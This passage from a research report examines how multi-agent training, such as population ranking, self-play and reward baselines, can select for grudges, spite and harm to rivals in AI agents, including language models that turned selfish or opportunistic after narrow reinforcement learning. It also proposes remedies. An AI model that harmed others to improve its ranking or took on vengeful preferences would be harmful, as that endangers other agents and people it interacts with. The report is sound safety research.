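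In larger groups, the strategies that invaded best had been trained for points. A single copy of the 16-state machine took over a population of 14 an average of 21% of the time, compared with 7% for a newcomer with no advantage. The strategies that best resisted invasion used signals. A lone invader displaced 13 TF1s only about 0.3% of the time, compared with 4% for 13 Grudgers. A population that selects by copying could therefore favour generally cooperative strategies while they are spreading and more exclusive ones once they are common.

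### Objective and memory

Both teams also trained memory-one strategies, which makes it easier to compare objectives. The last column is derived from the vectors and assumes that both players cooperate on the first move.

| Trained for | Cooperation after CC, CD, DC, DD | Two copies play |
|---|---|---|
| Total points | (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12) | After one slip, cooperation returns in about 100 rounds on average |
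| Total points, with only 0 or 1 allowed | (1, 0, 0, 0), which is Grim | After one slip, cooperation never returns |
| Taking over a population | Usually (1, 0, 0, 0) | The same |
| Score difference | (0.95, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperation ends after about 10 rounds, without any slip |

The strategy in the top row looks fairly forgiving, since it cooperates about half the time after a partner exploits it, but it never cooperates after exploiting a partner. If one of two copies defects by mistake, it keeps defecting until the other defects too, and both usually end up in mutual defection. They return to full cooperation only if both cooperate in the same round, which has about a 1.5% chance of happening after mutual defection. If a partner defects once and then always cooperates, there is a 48% chance that the strategy defects in every remaining round. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points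 a round, so, as with Win-Stay Lose-Shift, this may be exploitation rather than lasting retaliation.

Knight and colleagues describe the strategy trained on score difference as nearly the same as Grim, but it treats peaceful partners quite differently. After each round of mutual cooperation, it cooperates again with probability 0.9459, which leaves about a 5% chance of defecting. Once it has defected, it never cooperates again. Against a partner that always cooperates, it first defects after about 18 rounds on average. Harper and colleagues had expected this objective to produce something closer to extortion.

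The comparison between training for total points and training for takeover is less clear. Training for total points also produced Grim when each response had to be a probability of 0 or 1, and Knight and colleagues don't say whether their takeover training allowed probabilities in between. The difference could therefore come from the objective or from the range of responses allowed.

Longer memory lets a strategy distinguish an accidental defection from a pattern. A memory-one strategy has to respond to the tenth defection as it did to the first, unless its own last move was different. TF3 can count a few defections before it gives up. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a supercomputer search of strategies that remember three rounds, which found a small number that do well in populations of any size. One of them, CAPRI, accepts punishment after its own mistakes,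 punishes the other player's defections and takes opportunities to recover cooperation. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, found that mutation rate and replacement rate, together with memory, affected whether their populations ended in cooperation or defection.

### Later tournaments

A single large tournament can favour strategies that happen to suit its entrants. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, therefore ran about 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. They measured performance by median normalised rank, where 0 means first place and 1 means last. An earlier analysis by Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, included much higher noise. The grudge-holders did well in several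 settings (a dash again means outside the top 15):

| Setting | Spiteful Tit for Tat | Fool Me Once | Grudger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length, no noise | – | 0.061 | – |
| Fixed length, noise up to 10% | 0.051 | 0.059 | – |
| Random length, no noise | 0.059 | – | 0.070 |
| Random length, noise | 0.078 | – | 0.091 |
| Fixed length, noise anywhere below 50% | 0.063 | 0.074 | 0.067 |

Grudger is missing from the top 15 with noise up to 10% but comes fourth when the range extends to 50%, so noise doesn't favour forgiveness at every level. When errors are rare, a permanent grudge loses points because one mistake can end cooperation that would have benefited the strategy. As noise approaches 50%, the opponent's moves become almost random, cooperating no longer leads to cooperation in return, and defecting scores better whatever prompts it. Always-defect also made the top 15 in the wider range.

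Across all 195 strategies, those that cooperated more often after being exploited tended to rank worse. A linear model predicted that a strategy that always did so would rank lower than one that never did, by about 30% of the field in fixed-length matches without noise, 41% in matches of random length and 6% in matches with noise. These are correlations, and some of the more forgiving strategies do badly for other reasons. The tournament winners typically cooperated about half the time after being exploited, though some winners in tournaments without noise never did. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that a strategy should retaliate readily in short matches and be generous when there is noise. They also recommend not defecting first in long or noise-free matches, being slightly envious, using complex rules where they help, and matching the field's average level of cooperation.

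In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the original code of 63 entries from around 1980 and added them to the library. Among the resulting 272 strategies, the lookup table trained in 2017 still came first, and trained strategies took 11 of the top 13 places. Grudger and Fool Me Once missed the top 16. Gradual punishes each new defection with a longer run of defections, but it always ends the punishment and then offers two rounds of cooperation. It placed 14th, and an older version of it came 9th.

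Tit for Tat won 63% of the reruns of Axelrod's original tournament, whose entrants cooperated 75% of the time, but it wasn't among the top 16 in the larger field. When 1% noise was added to the original tournament, cooperation fell to 65%, and the new winner cooperated less often than Tit for Tat did. These results suggest that the best level of severity depends on the opponents.

Researchers have since brought language models into these tournaments. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models wrote complete strategies in ordinary language, which the researchers turned into Python programs and compared with human-written ones, including under noise. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) instead had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic choose each move in evolutionary tournaments against classic strategies. The chance of a match ending after each round was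 10%, 25% or 75%, so researchers can study the effect of match length. The models gave reasons for almost 32,000 decisions, which lets researchers compare a retaliatory move with its stated purpose. Selection in this kind of tournament changes how common each agent is, but it doesn't train the model to retaliate more or less.

### What carries over to neural policies

The opponents, the objective and noise probably affect other kinds of agent in the same direction, because their effects come from the payoffs rather than the form of the strategy. Harper and colleagues found that lookup tables, state machines and neural networks all did well when trained for points. Whatever kind of network it uses, an agent that often meets permanent grudges should learn to avoid provoking them if it can recognise what provokes them.

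The exact severity is less likely to carry over. The neural networks in these studies had a single hidden layer, and five nodes were enough for good results. Their inputs included running totals of both players' defections, so they did not have to learn to remember offences. A network in a game like Gathering would have to learn from images which actions were harmful and who was responsible, and then retain this information. It might fail to retaliate because it did not retain the offence, or it might retaliate against the wrong agent.

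Punishment also required unusually little sacrifice, because a strategy only had to withhold cooperation, whereas a neural agent may have to stop collecting rewards to chase an offender. Selection for grudges should be weaker when each further act of punishment means giving up rewards.

The training opponents matter too. The library contains many harsh strategies because people chose to write them. A league of a learner's past versions includes strategies that never forgive a defection only if training produced them or the researchers added them. Without them, early defection would be less risky, and the learner might defect first more often than the strategies trained on the library. Reinforcement learners also usually try random actions during training, which act somewhat like noise and could make their retaliation milder. But if the random actions stop before training ends, later updates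 may remove some of the forgiveness that this noise had made worthwhile.

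## How ranking agents against each other makes harm cheaper

Harper and colleagues scored each candidate strategy against a fixed library, so no candidate could get ahead by hurting another. This becomes possible when the agents being ranked also play each other. Population-based training copies high scorers over low scorers, so an agent can improve its prospects by raising its own score or by lowering a rival's. Macé and colleagues make the same point about training that keeps whichever agent scores highest, where harming the others directly raises an agent's chance of coming top.

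### When harming a rival pays

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that stable behaviour in a finite population is "spiteful", meaning that players act to lower their competitors' payoffs as well as to raise their own. The effect is strongest in small populations, because one player's actions noticeably change the average it has to beat.

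To see how this works, suppose selection acts on an agent's own payoff minus the average payoff of the other N − 1 agents:

selection score = own payoff − (sum of the others' payoffs) / (N − 1)

An act costs the agent c and takes h from one other agent. The agent's own payoff falls by c, and the others' average falls by h/(N − 1). The act therefore raises the agent's selection score if:

h / (N − 1) > c

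For an act that costs 1 point and takes 18 from the victim:

| Agents compared (N) | Fall in the others' average | Net change in selection score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | +17 |
| 10 | 2 | +1 |
| 19 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.46 | −0.54 |

With two agents, each one's selection score is the negative of the other's, so selection turns any game into a zero-sum game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection then both score 0, and neither player gains by cooperating.

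N is the number of agents that the program compares, which can be much larger than the number in a match. Repeating the act against more opponents multiplies the agent's own loss and the harm equally, so it doesn't change the condition. But if a single act takes h from every other agent, it improves the agent's relative score whenever h exceeds c, however large the population is.

A large population also gives no protection if the program compares agents two at a time on the result of their own match. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, a 2024 paper, describes a model of this kind by Morgan and Steiglitz (2003):

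dx_i/dt = x_i × Σ_j (g_ij − g_ji) x_j

Here x_i is the share of strategy i, and g_ij is its payoff against strategy j. A strategy spreads by outscoring the opponents it meets, as if N were 2 in every match. Morgan and Steiglitz note that spite cannot evolve under the standard replicator equation, which uses the population average instead. They also considered intermediate cases, in which a player's effective payoff is its own payoff minus β times its opponent's. Ranking N agents after each has played all the others corresponds to β = 1/(N − 1).

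Actual copying rules are coarser than these formulas. Besides the rule that replaces the bottom 20%, Jaderberg and colleagues tried one that compares an agent with another drawn at random. The agent copies the other's weights only if the other averaged higher over the last ten episodes and the difference passes a statistical test. A small advantage gained by harming rivals would often fail such a test. Under either rule, harm matters only if it changes which agent copies which, so hurting an agent that is already far behind achieves nothing.

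Weight updates also discourage harm that lowers an agent's own reward. Each agent trains on that reward for millions of steps between copying steps, and loses c each time it commits the harmful act. Ranking should therefore have the most influence on harm for which c is close to zero, and on anything that weight updates don't change, such as the rewards themselves.

### From cheap harm to retaliation

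Ranking lowers the net cost of a punishment from c to c − h/(N − 1). Suppose that an offender behaves better after a punishment, and that this raises the punisher's selection score by 3 points. If the punishment takes 18 points from the offender, the highest cost at which harm still pays is:

| Target | No ranking | 10 agents ranked | 40 agents ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| An offender who will then behave better | 3 | 5 | 3.46 |
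| An innocent agent | 0 | 2 | 0.46 |

Ranking raises both limits by the same amount. It favours harsher punishment but also makes some unprovoked harm advantageous, so it selects mainly for spite and only secondarily for grudges. If the victim can retaliate, the attacker stands to lose more, and the limit for harming an innocent agent falls. Ranking is therefore most dangerous when the victim can't tell who harmed it or has no chance to respond.

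Biologists have proposed a similar explanation for some punishment in nature. *Punishment*, a review of its possible functions, notes that when individuals compete locally, punishment could evolve simply because it leaves the punisher better off than its target. The target need not have done anything wrong, and the punisher could be an uninvolved third party. If an agent from a ranked population punishes cheats, it might therefore be just as willing to harm anybody else.

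Ranking also slightly reduces how much a player loses by staying in mutual defection. When two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma return from mutual defection to cooperation, each gains 2 points a round. But the partner's gain counts against the player in the ranking, so with N agents the return is worth only 2 − 2/(N − 1) points. With ten agents that is 1.78 points, 11% less than without ranking. With 40 agents the reduction is less than 3%.

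For the same reason, the threat of a grudge deters less. If players care only about ranking, Grim deters a partner from defecting when the continuation probability is at least:

(2 + 3w) / (4 + w), where w = 1/(N − 1)

For retaliation to sustain cooperation in a very large population, the chance of another round must be at least the usual 0.5, which means matches last two rounds on average. With ten agents, the average must be about 2.3 rounds, and with three agents, 4.5. With two agents, no finite match is long enough. Ranking therefore undermines cooperation in very small populations, even when agents retaliate.

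Whether this behaviour counts as spite depends on the definition. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that indiscriminate harm in small populations is selfish rather than spiteful, because the harmer gains from weaker competition. In their models, true spite evolves only if individuals direct the harm at others who are genetically unlike them. This report defines spite by payoffs in the game, so indiscriminate harm that lowers the agent's own score still counts.

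### Copying whoever did best

*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) analysed a market in which firms choose how much to produce, copy the most successful firm and occasionally experiment. In the long run they all produce the Walrasian quantity, the amount a firm would choose if it ignored its own effect on the price.

A version with three firms, from Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, shows why. The price is 120 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If each firm makes 30 units, each earns 900, and none can earn more by changing its output alone. This is the Cournot equilibrium, the Nash equilibrium of the market. Now suppose one firm raises its output to 36:

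| Outputs | Profit of the firm that expands | Profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | 900 | 900 |
| 36, 30, 30 | 864 | 720 |
| 36, 36, 36 | 432 | 432 |
| 40, 36, 36 | 320 | 288 |
| 40, 40, 40 | 0 | 0 |

The first expansion lowers the firm's profit by 36 points and each rival's by 180. The firm now has the highest profit in the market, so the others copy it and everyone's profit falls to 432. Another expansion, to 40, repeats the process until no firm earns anything. Copying the best performer is enough to spread an act that makes everyone poorer, though no firm is retaliating or needs a preference for harm.

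Apesteguia and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on whom the firms copy. If they copy successful opponents in their own market, they end up producing 40 units each. If they copy firms that face the same problem in other markets, they end up producing 30, because a firm that expands earns less than the firms it is compared with.

An experiment tested this with 162 people, who played 60 rounds in groups of three. Participants who saw only their own opponents' results produced 32.96 units on average, those who saw only results from other groups produced 30.32, and those who saw both produced 31.71. The order matched the theory, but the differences were much smaller than in simulations where players only imitated, apart from some random choices. The averages in those simulations were 37.7, 30.3 and 33.6. Participants often made choices that no one else they observed had just made, so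 imitation explains only part of what they did.

In *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) showed that the theory no longer uniquely predicts the Walrasian outcome if firms' costs differ even slightly, although that outcome still predicted behaviour well in their experiments.

In *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning*, Vriend (2000) made a comparison closer to AI training, using a genetic algorithm, which improves rules by selecting and varying them. Firms that learned from each other reached the competitive (Walrasian) outcome, while firms that selected only among their own rules reached the Cournot equilibrium. This suggests that copying between agents can produce harm that separate learning would not. Arifovic and Maschek (2006) dispute the result in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning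 in the Cobweb Model*, pointing to an earlier model by Arifovic in which both kinds of learning reached the competitive outcome.

### Ranking agents only against those they never play

Tournaments that reward the top places create the same incentive for the people who enter them. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players can occasionally subtract 100 points from their opponent's score, secretly and without losing any themselves. A player who wants only points has no reason to do this, but one who wants to rank highly always does, and would even give up a few points for the chance.

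Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants into two groups at random. Everyone in group A plays everyone in group B, and the organiser ranks each group separately. An entrant then can't improve its position by hurting an opponent, because the two never appear in the same ranking. In the theory of Apesteguia and colleagues, the same arrangement led to the milder outcome, with firms copying others that faced the same problem but were not their opponents.

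The split makes the results less informative. With 40 entrants, each would face 20 opponents (the post gives 19) instead of 39. Outsiders could also undo the remedy by running all the published strategies against each other or by comparing raw scores across the groups. If this unofficial ranking brought prestige, entrants would again have a reason to harm their opponents. The organiser could publish only the two rankings, but then nobody could tell whether second place was close to first.

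Oesterheld guesses that spite matters little in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, because they offer players few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves. Spite also matters less as the number of entrants grows, since a random opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other, their match is effectively zero-sum however many others take part.

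Population training could use the same split. Agents in each of two groups would play only agents from the other group, and the program would copy weights only within a group. A training run, unlike a public tournament, has no outside audience that could recombine the rankings. Macé and colleagues recommend selecting on absolute rather than relative performance. Any copying rule has to compare agents somehow, but the comparison adds no advantage to harming an opponent if the agents being compared can't affect each other's scores. Scoring them all against the same frozen opponents would also ensure that.

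### Evolved rewards in Cleanup and Harvest

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) applied population-based training to two mixed-motive games. In Cleanup, players collect apples worth 1 point each, but apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when few remain nearby, so greedy picking destroys the apple supply. In both games, a player could give up 1 point to tag another player, who lost 50.

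The researchers trained 50 agents in five-player games of 1,000 steps each. The program ranked each agent's policy by a running average of its own points, after subtracting those it lost for tagging others and in penalties. Some agents also received an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from how much each player had recently earned. Weight updates trained these agents' policies on the game's points plus the internal reward, while copying and random changes shaped the reward network.

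In one version, each agent had its own reward network, which the program selected based on that agent's own points. In another, all five players in an episode shared a reward network drawn from a separate population, and the program selected these networks based on the whole group's points. The researchers also compared random groups with groups of similarly cooperative agents.

| Groups | Internal reward | Total points in Cleanup | Total points in Harvest |
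|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random | Separate networks | No better | Moderately better |
| Similar cooperativeness | None | No better | No better |
| Similar cooperativeness | Separate networks | Very high | Very high |
| Random | Shared network | Very high | Very high |

Shared networks did about as well as an internal reward that earlier researchers had designed by hand. So a population could evolve rewards that supported cooperation, but with random groups it did so only when selection acted on the group's results.

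Ordinary free-riding explains why individual selection scored 0 in Cleanup, because an agent that cleans gives up apples while the others eat. The failure therefore isn't evidence of spite. The relative-payoff condition also predicts almost no additional pressure to harm others here. With 50 agents in the ranking, a tag lowers the others' average by 50/49, or 1.02 points, and loses the tagger 1 point. The net gain of 0.02 would be too small to distinguish from random differences between episodes. With ten agents, the same tag would gain more than 4.5 points.

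In Harvest, agents with separate reward networks tagged each other more than agents with the best shared networks did. Selection on group results would discourage tagging, because each tag lowers the group's total score by 51 points. But tagging was also more common with a different kind of shared network, which used players' expected future rewards instead of their recent ones, so whether selection acts on individuals or groups can't fully explain the difference. The researchers counted tags without separating retaliation from unprovoked attacks.

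The reward networks also had no direct information about who had tagged whom. They could learn to assign positive or negative value to other players' success, but they were poorly suited to learning to reward harm to a particular offender. Any grudge would more likely have been in the policy network, which had memory. In Cleanup, the best shared reward networks seem to have made other players' rewards rewarding in themselves. Those in Harvest were more complex, perhaps because agents also had to discourage overharvesting.

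Later researchers have continued to select or reward agents as groups. *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) evolves controllers that are each shared by a group of simulated animals, and scores each controller on its group's resources and survival. Transfers between members cancel out in this score, so taking resources from a groupmate doesn't raise it. Spite could still return between groups if rival groups were able to harm each other.

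*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes giving each agent a set of artificial genes and rewarding it for the success of others that share them. Relations could then range from full cooperation to full hostility, and one agent could cooperate with two others that are enemies of each other. Its authors expect an arms race of strategies. If they are right, hostility towards unrelated agents would come directly from the reward and would not require an earlier offence.

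### Which training methods rank co-players

Population-based training still routinely ranks agents. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes replacing 25% of the population with copies of the best agents at each selection step. Whether this encourages harm depends on whether the agents interact during scoring.

| Method | What the program compares | Can agents gain in the comparison by harming each other? |
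|---|---|---|
| Original population-based training | Scores of agents that each play alone | No |
| Capture the Flag | Chances of winning against each other | Yes, but the game already rewards this |
| Wang and colleagues, policies | Own points of agents that play together | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, shared reward networks | Total points of separate groups | No |
| Policy-Space Response Oracles with the replicator equation | Policies available to the same player, by payoff against the other player's mix | No |

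*Sample Factory* (2020) resembles Capture the Flag in this respect. It trained eight agents against each other in a first-person shooter and copied the best agent over any with less than half its win rate. The population is very small, but ranking gives agents no new reason for hostility in a two-player zero-sum game.

Much current work on mixed-motive games avoids ranking. *SocialJax* (2025), a collection of such games for testing learning methods, includes training on individual rewards and on a shared reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) adds a social term to the reward or to the weight updates, rather than evolving one through competition. An agent trained on its own absolute reward may still exploit or punish others, but it gains nothing merely because another agent does worse.

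Language-model training can reintroduce the comparison in a less obvious way. Many methods subtract an average reward, called a baseline, from the reward for each answer, and reinforce answers that beat it. Suppose a program averages the rewards of both players over K two-player games. A move that costs its player c and takes h from the opponent also lowers the baseline, and training favours it if:

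h / (2K − 1) > c

This is Schaffer's problem with N replaced by the 2K rewards in the average. With eight games, the average includes the agent's own reward and 15 others. A move that lowers the agent's reward by 1 point and its opponent's by 18 would score higher relative to the baseline than a harmless move, because it lowers the average of the other 15 rewards by 18/15, or 1.2 points.

Several recent methods avoid this, apparently for other reasons. *MARSHAL* (2025), which trains language models through self-play, calculates a separate average for each player role because some roles have an advantage. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) describes the same precaution. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) compares results across parallel games that start from the same random seed, rather than between the players in one game. Under these methods, a model can't make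 its own move look better just by lowering its opponent's reward.

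## Why the severity of a punishment can go untested in training

Noise and harsh opponents shaped the evolved strategies because they triggered retaliation or lowered the scores of strategies that provoked it. If cooperation never breaks down, the severity of a policy's retaliation doesn't affect its score. Macé and colleagues give a toy example in which training settles into cooperation, and each agent cooperates because the other would otherwise defect forever. Neither agent defects, so neither carries out the threat, and training never corrects its harshness.

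### Responses that never affect the score

With the usual payoffs, two Grims that play each other for ten rounds cooperate throughout and get 30 points each. So do two Tit for Tats, or a Grim and a Tit for Tat. The same goes for any memory-one strategies that open with cooperation and always cooperate after CC, whatever they would do after CD, DC or DD. Their scores are equal, so a program that copies high scorers doesn't favor any of them.

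Weight updates don't help either. Let a be the probability that an agent cooperates after its partner has exploited it (CD). If the partner's policy is fixed, a small increase in a changes the agent's expected reward at a rate of:

(expected number of times CD occurs) × (value of cooperating after CD − value of defecting after CD)

If the agent never cooperates while its opponent defects (CD) during training, its reaction to that outcome gets no direct update, however much reward that reaction would lose. In a neural network the same weights produce many responses, so updates made for other situations can still change the reaction, but only as a side effect.

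Now suppose each move has a 1% chance of flipping. Two players make 20 moves in ten rounds, so the chance of at least one flip is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If one player's move flips in round 5, two Grim players get 1 point instead of 3 in each of the five remaining rounds, so each loses 10 points. Two Tit for Tat players take turns defecting and lose an average of 2.5 points each over the same rounds. Across all episodes, including those without a flip, a Grim pair averages about 28.2 points per player and a Tit for Tat pair about 29.5.

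That difference is large enough for selection to act on, but it shrinks quickly as errors become rarer. At a slip rate of 0.1%, only 2% of episodes contain a slip, and the difference falls to about 0.13 points out of 30. Random variation in scores could easily hide it.

### Neutral drift

When variants do equally well, their shares in a population change only by chance, which biologists call neutral drift. A single newcomer that does as well as the rest takes over a population of N with probability 1/N. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) applies this to a group game in which players can contribute, free-ride, stay out or punish. Once punishers have taken over, a cooperator who never punishes earns the same as they do, so such cooperators can replace the punishers by drift.

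Population-based training can drift in the same way. If all agents cooperate and score about the same, which of them land in the top and bottom 20% is a matter of luck. The program still replaces the bottom agents with copies of the top ones, so one agent's untested reaction can spread to the whole population.

Binmore and Samuelson (1996) study the general form of this problem in *Evolutionary Drift and Equilibrium Selection*. Some equilibria prescribe the same behaviour in play but different reactions to events that never happen. These equilibria form connected sets, and a population can drift from one equilibrium to another within a set. Whether the population stays in the set often depends on small disturbances, so Binmore and Samuelson argue that a model has to include drift to predict the outcome.

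Drift can also weaken a threat until it no longer deters, as when always-cooperators replace Tit for Tat. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proved that something similar can happen to any equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma if matches are long enough, because some neutral newcomer can always drift in and give a second newcomer an advantage.

*Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis* (Hintze and Adami, 2012) describes a simulation in which punishment drifted. The 1,024 individuals played in groups of five, and the program multiplied each group's contributions by a factor r and divided the result equally among its members. Each individual had one gene for its probability of contributing and another for its probability of punishing those who didn't. With r at 4.5, cooperation was common, and the punishment probabilities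 were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they would be if selection didn't act on them.

The drift left cooperation vulnerable. In the approximate theory, cooperation spreads if r is greater than 5 − 4p, where p is the average probability of punishing. At r = 4.5, p has to stay above about 0.13. If it drifts lower, defectors can return, and punishment becomes useful again. But the simulation is only indirect evidence about severity, because this gene controlled only how often individuals punished and the fine was fixed.

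A preference for simple strategies could decide between some strategies that are otherwise left to drift. *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1991) analyses strategies as finite state machines and uses a definition of stability that, according to García and van Veelen, takes complexity into account. Grim and Tit for Tat each need two states, while always-cooperate needs one. If each extra state slightly lowered a strategy's score, selection would favour dropping an unused punishment altogether, but it would not favour Tit for Tat over Grim.

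### When errors favour forgiveness

If errors are always possible, any sequence of moves can occur, so every reaction has some effect on the score. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Boyd, 1989) showed that a strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence. Always-defect meets this condition, and so does a modified Tit for Tat. Grim should also meet it when errors are rare enough, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone.

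A small group of forgiving players can still do better than Grim, by an argument that Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) made in *Evolution and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*. Suppose a newcomer plays like Grim until cooperation breaks down, then cooperates once as a signal. If its partner does the same, they both go back to cooperating, and otherwise the newcomer defects for good. With m rounds left when they can first signal, the totals for the row player are:

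| | Against a signaller | Against a Grim |
|---|---|---|
| Signaller | 3m | m − 1 |
| Grim | m + 4 | m |

The contest between signallers and Grim works like the one between retaliators and defectors, with Grim in the defector's role. Signallers therefore do better if their share of the population exceeds 1/(2m − 3), where m is the number of rounds left. With five rounds left, that threshold is 14%. Maskin (2009), in *Evolution, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, explains the argument for players who care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, in which case even a tiny group of signallers can invade.

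Ordinary weight updates may not teach agents to forgive. In self-play the partner is a copy of the learner, but each update treats the partner's policy as fixed, so whether forgiving a slip raises the learner's reward depends on what the partner does after its own mistake. If the partner goes back to cooperating, forgiving earns 3m points over the m remaining rounds and permanent defection earns m + 4, so forgiving is better when more than two rounds remain. But the memory-one version of Grim keeps defecting after its own slip, and a learner that forgives it loses a point. Two such agents could keep defecting for the rest of the episode after every accident without training making them milder.

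Maskin reports that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, when errors are rare and players are patient, at least one evolutionarily stable strategy exists and every such strategy earns nearly as much as full cooperation. Grim is "too inflexible" to be stable, and mistakes disrupt Tit for Tat too easily. Win-Stay Lose-Shift is stable with his payoffs (3, 2, 0 and −1). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, an unconditional defector alternates between 5 and 1 against it and averages 3, the same as a cooperator. Errors can therefore favour shorter punishments, but a punishment that is too short no longer deters defection.

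*Trembles may support cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma game* also finds that mistakes weaken punishment but can stabilise some conditional cooperators, as long as the benefit of cooperation is neither too low nor too high relative to its cost.

Errors eliminate permanent punishments that lower both players' scores, but those that benefit the punisher can survive. In another of Maskin's games, two players get 2 points each per round until one deviates. From then on, the offender gets 1 point per round and the other player gets 4. Their combined total rises from 4 to 5, the highest possible, so no newcomer can gain by offering the punisher a return to the earlier arrangement.

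### Who brings defection back during training

Some defection usually occurs when agents train in a population, because random exploration makes them defect by accident. Half of all random moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma are defections, but random actions in a game like Gathering seldom harm a rival, so they test retaliation less often.

Frozen copies from early in training can supply defectors that never learn to cooperate. Exploiters may defect too, but an exploiter trained to earn points for itself will learn to cooperate if the target's retaliation deters it. After that, only the exploiter's remaining random moves test the target's punishment. New agents are another source of defection. Maskin (2010), in *Culture, Cooperation, and Repeated Games*, suggests that immigrants could help a society evolve cooperation because they bring both new behaviour and misunderstandings. Freshly trained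 agents could do the same for a league.

Whether the learner becomes milder or harsher depends on which kinds of partner defect against it. Suppose its partner defects for the first time with m rounds left. The partner is either a reciprocator, such as Tit for Tat, that slipped, or an unconditional defector. A strategy that forgives the first defection and defects permanently after a second earns more than Grim if the probability that the first defection was a slip is greater than 1/(2m − 3).

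Suppose that reciprocators slip 1% of the time in a ten-round match and 5% of the pool are frozen defectors. If the partner defects in round 1, the chance that it slipped is 16%. With nine rounds left, forgiving is the better choice when that chance is above about 7%, so the learner should forgive. If 20% of the pool are frozen defectors, the chance of a slip falls to 4%, and the learner does better to defect from then on. But a first defection in round 5 is almost certainly a slip in either pool, because a frozen defector would have defected earlier. A network with memory could therefore learn to be unforgiving at the start of a match and lenient later.

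Grim and Tit for Tat score the same against unconditional defectors, but Grim does better against opponents that keep switching between cooperation and defection regardless of what the other player does. Against one that alternates every round, Tit for Tat averages 2.5 points a round and Grim about 3. Selection would therefore favour grudges in a pool with many such opponents, and forgiveness in a pool of reciprocators that occasionally defect by mistake.

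Developers can deliberately test how agents punish defection. Macé and colleagues suggest searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful reactions to them. In a simple version, developers would force one agent to defect at random moments, including late in training, and then check whether the pair returns to cooperating.

### Four routes from retaliation to spite

A policy that retaliates harshly in one game may not do so elsewhere. Macé and colleagues are more concerned about agents that come to want harm for its own sake, partly because agents tend to protect their preferences from change. They describe four ways training could produce such a preference, including through a vengeful disposition.

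A preference for revenge could work as a commitment device. Suppose a partner can take 4 points from an agent in the last round, and the agent can then give up 1 point to make the partner lose 6. A purely self-interested agent won't retaliate, and the partner knows it can take the points safely. If the agent is known to be vengeful, the partner leaves it alone, and the agent keeps the 4 points it would otherwise have lost.

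The evidence for this route comes from economic models in which agents pursue their own preferences while selection acts on the resulting payoffs. The route works only if others can recognise the preference. Macé and colleagues cite a 2007 model by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya in which selection doesn't favour unobservable preferences about other players' payoffs. If partners can't tell vengeful agents from others, they treat both alike, and the vengeful agent loses an extra point each time it takes revenge. Frozen opponents are unlikely to recognise a disposition that emerged after their training ended, unless the agent reveals it within the episode.

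Spite could also be a **direct proxy for reward**, because harming others raises an agent's score in a zero-sum game or a ranking. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models through self-play on two-player zero-sum language games, which supply unlimited training data, and reports broad gains in reasoning. These gains show that such training can have effects beyond the games, but not whether those effects include spite. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, investigated whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games generalises to spitefulness, but had not published the results when it reviewed its work for 2025.

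The closest published evidence is about selfishness. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a language model to maximise its payoff in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. It then made more selfish choices on other tests, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum with another who has no say. The experiment is weak evidence about vengefulness, because selfishness is different from spite and the cooperative opponent gave the model little to retaliate against.

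A third route is **copying from people**. Human data contain plenty of revenge, and Macé and colleagues quote a review which reports that people choosing a punishment pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will deter. A model that imitates them could learn to treat harm to an offender as a goal. But human data also contain examples of cooperation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* found that models initially inclined to cooperate became opportunistic under standard multi-agent reinforcement learning. Later training can therefore override habits copied from people, though in this case it made the models worse partners.

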